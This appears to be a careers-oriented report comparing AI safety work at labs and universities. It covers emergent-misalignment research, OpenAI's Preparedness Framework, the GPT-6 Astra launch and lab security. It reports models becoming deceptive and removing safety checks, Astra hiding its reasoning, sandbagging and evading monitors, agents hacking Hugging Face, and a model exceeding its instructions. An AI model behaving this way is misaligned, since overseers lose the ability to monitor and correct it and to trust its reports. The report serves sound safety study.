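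These models had learned by imitating complete answers. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, using reinforcement learning, in which the model gets only a score for each answer. When they rewarded wrong answers, misalignment appeared again. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the team suspected that the model already had some representation of a bad character and that training brought it out. In its reasoning, o3-mini did sometimes adopt another identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

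To find such a character inside GPT-4o, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the model's middle layer. It then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 test questions and calculated for each latent

Δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before.

A large Δ shows that a latent became more active, which might only be a side effect of misalignment. The team therefore took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and tested each by steering. If *h* is the list of activations for one token and *d* is the latent's direction, steering replaces *h* with

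*h* + α*d*,

where α sets the strength. If a latent helps to cause misalignment, a positive α should make the original model behave worse, and a negative α should make the fine-tuned model behave better. The team kept α low enough that at most 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. It ended up with ten latents that did both.

The most powerful latent responded to text in which morally dubious characters speak. The examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include wartime German airmen joking about their raids and a man boasting about a system for seducing women. Wang and colleagues called this latent the "toxic persona". Several other latents responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. The team's explanation, which is close to Evans's, is that a model learns many characters from the internet and that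 training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers.

The toxic persona latent might also serve as an early warning. When 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the latent was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data.

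When OpenAI took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code, its misalignment score fell to about zero after only 120 examples. Retraining on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, although that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours were still slightly above their original level when the retraining ended. Wang and colleagues caution that light retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

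The more realistic experiments gave mixed results. Training on real human mistakes, such as bad answers to maths problems, caused almost no misalignment once the team excluded models that had become incoherent, which is reassuring for a company that trains on human data. But models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks, although they scored zero on the main misalignment test. The paper also discloses that one of OpenAI's internal helpful-only models sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked about ordinary problems. OpenAI let its staff publish this, though no outsider could have found it.

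Wang and colleagues say the project raised their opinion of sparse autoencoders, which quickly gave them hypotheses to test. This fits Nanda's view that the tool works best when researchers don't know what to look for. But the team admits that its task was fairly easy, because others had already found the bad behaviour and written questions that brought it out, and the fine-tuning had been brief. A simpler method also worked in a small open model. Anna Soligo and colleagues subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones, and found a direction that controlled misalignment in much the same way.

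### What the access was worth

OpenAI's access let its staff test a causal explanation in the model that millions of people were using. Truthful AI made the discovery without that access, using a small dataset adapted from one that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues had published. The discovery also depended on the group's willingness to follow up a strange result, and the group was free to drop its original question about self-knowledge as soon as it found a better one. OpenAI's researchers took up a question that outsiders had raised about the company's own product, and nobody can know whether they would have found the effect unprompted.

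Much of the later work cost little to run. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Edward Turner and others that used open models small enough for a university group to experiment on. The study produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and the rate of misaligned answers reached 40 per cent with 14 billion parameters.

University researchers have since done a similar internal analysis on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn used sparse autoencoders on four such models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak characters, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the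 time. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a public training corpus for text that activates these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Their paper came fourteen months after OpenAI's, and the university and lab findings are similar. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also found that some features weaken, and that reactivating certain ones makes the model behave well again.

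Some questions can still only be studied inside a lab. OpenAI later ran the reverse experiment, mixing a small amount of training on good traits into a realistic reinforcement-learning run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, including in areas the training had not covered. If OpenAI releases such a model, outsiders can run the public tests on it but not the internal ones, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the training.

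The gap in computing power is widest for researchers who want to train large models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* estimates that a frontier model in 2025 needs more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the calculations) and hundreds of millions of dollars. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics, so applicants have reason to ask which models and how many chips the team can use.

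Truthful AI and its co-authors put their paper online in February 2025, and OpenAI released its follow-up on 18 June. *Nature* published the original study on 14 January 2026, almost eleven months after it first appeared. The wait didn't hold up the science, because other groups had started from the online version. Referees whom the authors had not chosen examined the work for *Nature*, and a refereed paper there can greatly help a young academic's career. OpenAI's team thanked Evans and Anthropic's Sam Marks, among others, for comments on the follow-up. These commenters were well placed to find mistakes but had no power to stop the paper.

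### Who publishes what

Two projects aren't enough to show what labs and universities usually do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked at 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. It split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so if two of four work at OpenAI, the company gets half the paper and half its citations.

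| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies together | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, but the companies received 50 per cent more citations. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. About 16 per cent of the companies' papers were on that subject, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'.

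Citations measure attention, and a paper about ChatGPT or Claude will attract attention whatever its quality. The figure for Google covers the whole company, not only its AI lab. OpenAI's total is too low because the data omit one of its papers, which has around 13,000 citations. The sample also excludes nonprofits, so Truthful AI gets no credit for emergent misalignment.

Strauss and colleagues are most concerned about what companies don't study. Corporate safety research increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models before release, while university researchers do most of the work on bias. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with a group of high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six corporate papers covered behavioural problems like persuasion and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and none covered addiction to chatbots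 or relationships with them. Only four papers in the whole database examined how companies moderate and filter content. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

Universities hardly did better, with only 6 per cent of their papers on the same subjects. They published far more papers than companies on misinformation (53 to 8) and medicine (53 to 9). In proportion to their total output, the two groups published about equally on behavioural problems, while companies published twice as much on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation if universities neglect most of the same subjects. Lack of access to usage records is a likely reason.

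The method also makes the exact figures uncertain. The high-risk counts come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. The keywords listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about diagnosing patients. An OpenAI model assigned each safety paper to one of eight categories, and some papers on sycophancy ended up under alignment. Most importantly, the study counts only publications, and much of Anthropic's safeguards work is never published.

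Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to records from released models, with protection from lawsuits for both sides. Without such access, a university researcher studying how chatbots affect their users has to rely on public incidents and a few collections of chats. A lab researcher has much better data, but the company may not want the results published.

### Krueger's choice, and the case for industry

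David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, explained in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) why he had just accepted a post at Cambridge rather than work in industry. His main reason was that he could train more people. He guessed that a professor can produce around ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in a company. He also wanted tenure and the freedom to speak. He noted that many academics distrust employees of large technology companies, and he doubted that such companies would support regulation that threatened their business. He also disliked coding and didn't want a boss, and he acknowledged that such preferences matter.

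The ten-to-three estimate is a quick guess with no data behind it. A reader summarising the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, doubted that direct mentoring matters so much. He thought that students can learn to do research in any good doctoral programme, and that a strong paper might bring more people into the field by giving them problems to work on. Several groups were working on emergent misalignment within months, for example, though reading a good paper doesn't replace having a supervisor.

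Krueger agreed that industry offers more resources, fewer other duties, and a chance to influence the company that builds the most powerful AI. Other readers added that research positions are easier to get than tenure-track posts at leading universities, and that an industry salary leaves more to donate. One pointed out that almost all the influential recent work on language models had come from companies. A professor's own research might therefore achieve little, and her main contribution would be training students who leave for the labs. Krueger replied that academics could work with industry or press governments for money for computing, and that small models can teach more than many people expect. Later work on emergent misalignment supports his point about small models.

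Krueger thought the choice depended largely on how soon very powerful AI arrives. He expected academia to become clearly better "within 5-10 years", so someone would have to be very confident that such AI was coming soon to prefer industry. He agreed that the figure was more like 10 to 15 years for someone just starting a doctorate. A student who starts now and expects dramatic changes by 2030 can't rely on this argument, but might still prefer a university for its independence.

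In September 2022, a year into the job, Krueger still favoured planning for a longer wait, partly because he feared that little could be done if time was short. One reader objected that a researcher's effort counts for more now because far more people will be working on the problem in 20 years. Krueger also had the impression that large models were awkward to use even inside companies, and that companies preferred large group projects that their leaders directed. Someone at DeepMind replied that he was right about the large groups but mostly wrong about the rest.

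### Is safety research too insular?

Krueger has also criticised safety researchers for talking mainly to one another. In 2023 he listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Transformer broadens this into a criticism of the field. Many safety researchers in labs and nonprofits live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, know each other socially and move between the same employers. Much of the nonprofits' money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the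 article discloses.

Such a group can mistake agreement for evidence. Critics compare research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't read or publish in the established venues. Commercial pressure makes this worse in a company. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. He is one anonymous source, but if he is right, outside readers can't correct for the bias because they never see some of the results.

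Defenders reply that the usual academic process is slow and often poor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in frontier AI research. Reviewers are overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviewing. Some of Krueger's readers also worried that strict standards would discourage speculative ideas that nobody yet knows how to test. He and others suggested a compromise in which a new idea can be rough, but once people have argued about it for years without agreeing, somebody should define the terms or run an experiment.

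The criticism applies less to some projects than to others. Truthful AI is part of the Berkeley community that Transformer describes, and it first posted its result online before peer review. But it chose a question that other researchers could test, and they did, on other models and with other data. It also submitted the work to *Nature*. Lab teams can do some of this too. Wang and colleagues published their prompts and examples of their training data, so outsiders can repeat the fine-tuning on open models, although nobody outside OpenAI can check what they found in GPT-4o's activations.

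## Testing models and writing safety reports at OpenAI

The OpenAI staff who test models for dangerous abilities work towards a launch, whereas university researchers usually publish when they think their results are ready. OpenAI's executives use the test results to decide whether customers get the model and on what terms. The rules for this work are in the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains the thresholds that OpenAI applied to its newest models in September 2026.

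### What the framework covers

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, and staff must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, without frontier AI. Finally, the damage must be immediate or impossible to prevent once it has begun.

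OpenAI tracks three capabilities on this basis and sets two thresholds for each. In the table below, a zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
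| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does AI research better than people can, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

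A High model makes an existing danger much worse, and OpenAI must have adequate protections before releasing it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI must protect against it during development too, even if it never plans to release the model, because someone could steal the model or the model could do damage inside the company. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified protections adequate for a Critical model.

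The criteria exclude some well-known risks. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Strauss and colleagues found very few company papers on some subjects, including persuasion. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) into research categories, which staff study without a High or Critical threshold. OpenAI still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and has drawn on it for a separate document about legal requirements in California and the European Union.

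### From a test to a decision

Before testing, staff write threat models and choose tests that match them. For biological weapons, the tests follow the five stages of making one, from the idea to the release, and include questions about what to do when a laboratory process goes wrong.

Every model that the framework covers first goes through automated tests. Staff set in advance the score on each test that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. They try to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use its most powerful settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since users often find ways to get more from a model after its release. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts, a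 study in a biology laboratory or an assessment by an outside organisation.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It doesn't rely on scores alone, because a test may be flawed or too easy. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work and the remaining risk. The group can then ask for more evidence or recommend a launch, a more limited release or stronger protections.

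The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the advisory group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The company's leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time and chooses its chair. A tenured professor who gives an unwelcome opinion has much better protection than a member whose reappointment depends on the people she advises. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision to launch.

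A competitor's release can also change the protections a threshold requires, even when testing staff have judged a model's abilities correctly. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

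Unlike outside researchers, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold very sensitive information. The public gets the system card, where OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of the testing, the results for each tracked capability and its reasons for deploying the model. For a model above the High threshold, it has also committed to describing the protections. OpenAI can shorten or redact any of this, for instance to protect trade secrets.

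A system card draws on the work of many teams. The summary for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, covers cyberattacks, jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring, hidden instructions in web pages and the treatment of users under 18. After the launch, OpenAI updated the card on 22 September to add results from revised alignment tests, and again a week later for a new agent product built on the model (OpenAI, 2026). Nobody outside the company has to approve a card before it is published, and the first people to read it may already be using the model.

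### The head of preparedness

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for someone to lead this work, at a salary of $555,000 plus shares. Chief executive Sam Altman warned that the job would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately" (Fortune, 2025). The duties included leading the technical strategy behind the framework, developing threat models, running capability tests and setting risk thresholds, working with research, policy and product teams (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

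Some of the requirements in OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* would suit a senior academic, such as deep expertise in machine learning, AI safety, security or a related field, and experience of rigorous evaluations of complex systems. But the company also wanted someone who could make important technical judgements under uncertainty, get colleagues with different interests to agree on safety decisions, and deliver good work on tight deadlines. Unlike a professor, who can end a paper by calling for more research, the head of preparedness may have to say on a particular day whether the evidence is good enough. Under the framework, somebody else then decides whether to launch.

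### A team that may or may not exist

Within seven months of advertising the post, OpenAI had reorganised Safety Systems, the department the new head was to join. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had led Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. Stan, citing a report in *Wired*, writes that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in July 2026 that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

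Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, expands on the *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. The article said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly called this streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI denied the report the next day. A spokesperson said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, who was by then described as head of safety. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added the denial and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

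Both accounts describe specialists in charge of separate risks, but they differ on whether those specialists still form a team. This matters because a model that is good at both hacking and concealing its reasoning is more dangerous than separate assessments of the two abilities might suggest, so someone has to consider them together. The Safety Advisory Group is meant to do this, but it relies on reports that other people write.

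Putting safety under research can let safety staff influence training early, when changes are easier to make, but it also means that the executive responsible for research progress manages the people who might delay it. Glaese's public comments in August suggest that she was willing to accept delays. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she wanted staff to concentrate on bringing training runs up to the new safety requirements, and accepted that their other work would have to wait. She made these comments just after a very public failure at OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of how the arrangement would work in a quieter year.

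The first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team until OpenAI moved him to other research in 2024.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

In a preliminary finding announced on 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

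OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the testing staff then decided which side of the line the model was on. They began with ExploitBench, a set of known software flaws for which a model has to write working attacks, and Astra scored 100 per cent. The score was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the flaws and their solutions might have been in the training data. So the staff built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing less text. In one attack it used two previously unreported flaws, and OpenAI began notifying the software's maintainers.

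Human experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack. When someone opened a web file, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

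Staff also had to show that the protections were good enough. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. That left about one in twelve for the classifiers and investigators to catch. An incident in July prompted another test. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff then gave the models extremely hard tasks in a simulation, with the surrounding security systems left as bait. Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. These models ran without the usual cyber protections, so the figures don't describe the product customers use.

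OpenAI monitors a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls this text better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When staff told Astra to do badly on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. When they asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's monitors. OpenAI responds that Astra mostly did this on instruction, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

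That answer is reasonable but incomplete. If a model can hide its reasoning on request, its good test results are also less convincing, because testers have less reason to trust what it writes. OpenAI acknowledged that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Its staff had found an important weakness in one of the protections for the launch, and the company published the finding on launch day.

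The launch went ahead on 3 September, with restrictions. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced security work, including writing a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a small group of testers could use the full cyber abilities. OpenAI conceded in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that this limit would also stop some businesses and public agencies from finding and fixing their own vulnerabilities. It also means that a university group with the standard version can't repeat the tests that led to Astra's Critical rating.

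OpenAI has not named the person who approved the launch, and its announcements use "we" throughout. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The public doesn't know whether the group was unanimous, asked for more time or proposed the restrictions itself. Staff supplied the evidence for the Critical designation and tested the protections. Their work probably changed the launch considerably, but there is no public record of what they recommended.

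It is also hard to tell how closely OpenAI followed its own rules. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the text before any model became Critical. It announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that an update would come, but the designation two weeks later used the 2025 thresholds and mentioned no new version. The framework also called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified protections that met a Critical standard. The company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether those controls met a Critical standard, which only OpenAI judged.

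Some staff gained authority over decisions short of a launch. If monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Astra also had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it for their own work. These are decision rights in the sense introduced earlier, but they apply to a particular run or to use inside the company, and the leadership still decides whether to launch a model.

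### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model sometimes did things that its instructions didn't permit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

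The problem was the model's failure to stay within its instructions, not a new dangerous ability. Under the framework, obedience to instructions is one possible protection against harm that a model causes by itself. If a model that is very good at hacking can't be trusted to follow its instructions, OpenAI loses that protection and has to rely on monitoring the model and limiting what it can access. Staying within scope was also one of the main improvements that OpenAI had claimed for GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. A newer version evidently doesn't always behave as well as its predecessor, so staff have to repeat the tests each time.

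This is the best public evidence that testing at OpenAI can stop a planned release. The decision to delay was probably easier than it would have been for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI already sold a very capable model that customers could use instead. Again, no named person has taken responsibility for the decision. Someone must have run the tests and persuaded colleagues to take the results seriously, but OpenAI has not described that discussion.

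By November the company had divided a model's development into three stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, which gives testing staff more chances to object than a single review before launch. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the 2025 framework the Safety Advisory Group reviews every covered deployment, but here OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The looser wording may reflect the larger number of reviews, many of them routine, but an applicant could ask which ones still go to the group.

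### Why David Robinson resigned

David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches during three and a half years at OpenAI. In October 2026 he resigned and explained why in an *Atlantic* article titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the protections when problems appear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He argued that a company can tolerate such failures only while they are small. As models become more capable, one mistake could do too much damage for anyone to learn from it in time. He cited the agents that attacked Hugging Face and a model that got round restrictions on its internet access. He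 blamed a culture of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints".

Robinson wants labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which use several layers of protection so that one person's error can't cause a disaster. He thinks they should hire safety experts from such industries. He also wants new science, because current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave well once people are using it. According to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he agrees with other staff who left recently that the companies are too careless, but he believes the solution has to go deeper than particular rules or new laws, even though he helped write the rules.

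OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that tests can't anticipate everything people will do with a model. The framework lists gradual release to larger groups of users as a possible protection. A company that kept its models in the laboratory until they were perfect would learn about many problems later, and defenders would get fewer chances to fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Robinson also complains that OpenAI moves too fast. In its November post, the company says it does slow down, and points to the pauses in training, the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and its use of several layers of protection, so that the failure of one need not cause harm.

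Much of what Robinson asked for was layers of protection, and OpenAI is not using trial and error on the public when it holds back a model because of internal tests. But it introduced many of the new measures only after the attack on Hugging Face, and acknowledges that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. This matches Robinson's description of a company that learns by trial and error. The disagreement is largely about whether the next failure will also be small enough to learn from, which test results cannot settle.

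The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers understand fairly well how a reactor can fail and can calculate how much an extra safety system helps. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, as Robinson's call for new science implies. Adopting airport safety practices would probably prevent some careless mistakes, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet, but it wouldn't show whether a model is aligned.

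His account also comes from one person who was leaving, and it describes a culture, which is hard for outsiders to check. But he had seen a dozen launches from the inside and knew what the reports contained. His career shows the limits of this kind of job. He helped write the rules and was responsible for what the company told the public about its tests, but he still concluded that he couldn't make the company careful enough.

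### Earlier studies of ethics staff

Technology companies employed people to raise moral objections long before they tested models for cyberattacks. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people in Silicon Valley whose job was to deal with ethical problems across a company, and called them "ethics owners". They found that three beliefs common in these companies shaped the work: that clever engineers could work out ethical questions themselves, that moral problems needed technical solutions, and that ethics had to be compatible with profit. The ethics owners had to work within these beliefs while trying to change how their colleagues built products.

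*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with technology workers who were trying to bring AI ethics into product development. It describes a gap between what companies promised and what they did. The workers struggled to get attention because their companies prioritised product launches. Managers rewarded progress that they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations separated the workers from colleagues whose knowledge and support they needed. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised groups.

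Both studies rely on what ethics staff said about their own jobs, so they are better evidence of how the work felt than of how often companies ignored good advice. Most of the people they describe also had no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI isn't supposed to launch a covered model without a report from the testing staff, so they don't have to ask for a place on the agenda. They also report results as numbers, such as the share of attacks that succeed, which engineers and executives are used to. Both give preparedness staff an advantage over the people Ali and colleagues interviewed.

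Measurement has its own risk, though, because managers may pay most attention to the dangers that have a score. OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework partly because of how it had defined severe harm, so staff who worry about persuasion have no threshold to point to. The older complaints about launches and reorganisations still largely apply. The ethics workers of 2023 would have recognised Robinson's "perpetual sprints" and the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's testing staff got a new head and a new chain of command a few weeks before their first Critical model.

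## Security work after the incidents of summer 2026

Robinson cited the attack on Hugging Face as a failure of OpenAI's culture. It was also a failure of security, and the company's security staff had to work out what had happened and stop it.

Security teams have traditionally defended labs against people. The security goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to prevent theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models. Now that models can act as agents, the same staff must also keep the lab's own AI inside the systems it has permission to use.

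### Five levels of protection

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's classifiers or account bans, and the lab can't recall it. Keeping out an amateur costs far less than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, so a lab has to decide which attackers to defend against. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop at each.

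| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the theft is a top priority for them |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for defending against level 5 attackers, which it describes as having a state's infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. To meet the definition, a lab only needs protections that could "plausibly" stop such an attacker. The lab can hardly test those protections against techniques that nobody outside an intelligence agency has seen.

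Moving from level 3 to level 5 would change daily work for everyone at a lab. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says some researchers still had weights on their own hardware, even laptops, and expects labs to confine weights to data centres. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks the companies would also have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. A researcher might wait days for approval of a software package she could otherwise install in a minute, or run experiments on weights she can't copy. Gupta points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that such steps could slow model development.

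Labs don't usually announce which level they have reached. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Rosen said on the record that neither company was fully at level 3.

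Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed the company without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating. But in August Anthropic had conceded that its security for its more capable models wasn't good enough. It described states with new chains of unknown software flaws, and sophisticated insiders, as "out of scope" for its current protections, and added that no frontier developer met that standard. Since level 3 includes insiders, the admission is broadly consistent with the newspaper's report.

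Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require labs to do much more. Rosen thinks the labs would also need the government's help, including classified assessments of the threats they face. The labs are already recruiting from the intelligence services, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

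Research secrets are harder to guard than weights. Weights are files, so a lab can list who has access to them. A better way of training a model may be spread across source code, chat messages and several employees' memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give it away. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways such knowledge could leak and proposes five levels of protection, modelled on those for weights. A researcher who moves from a university will therefore probably have to say much less to old colleagues.

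### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company's new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were running so many autonomous agents that older ways of controlling access no longer worked. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team directed a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, and over research when necessary.

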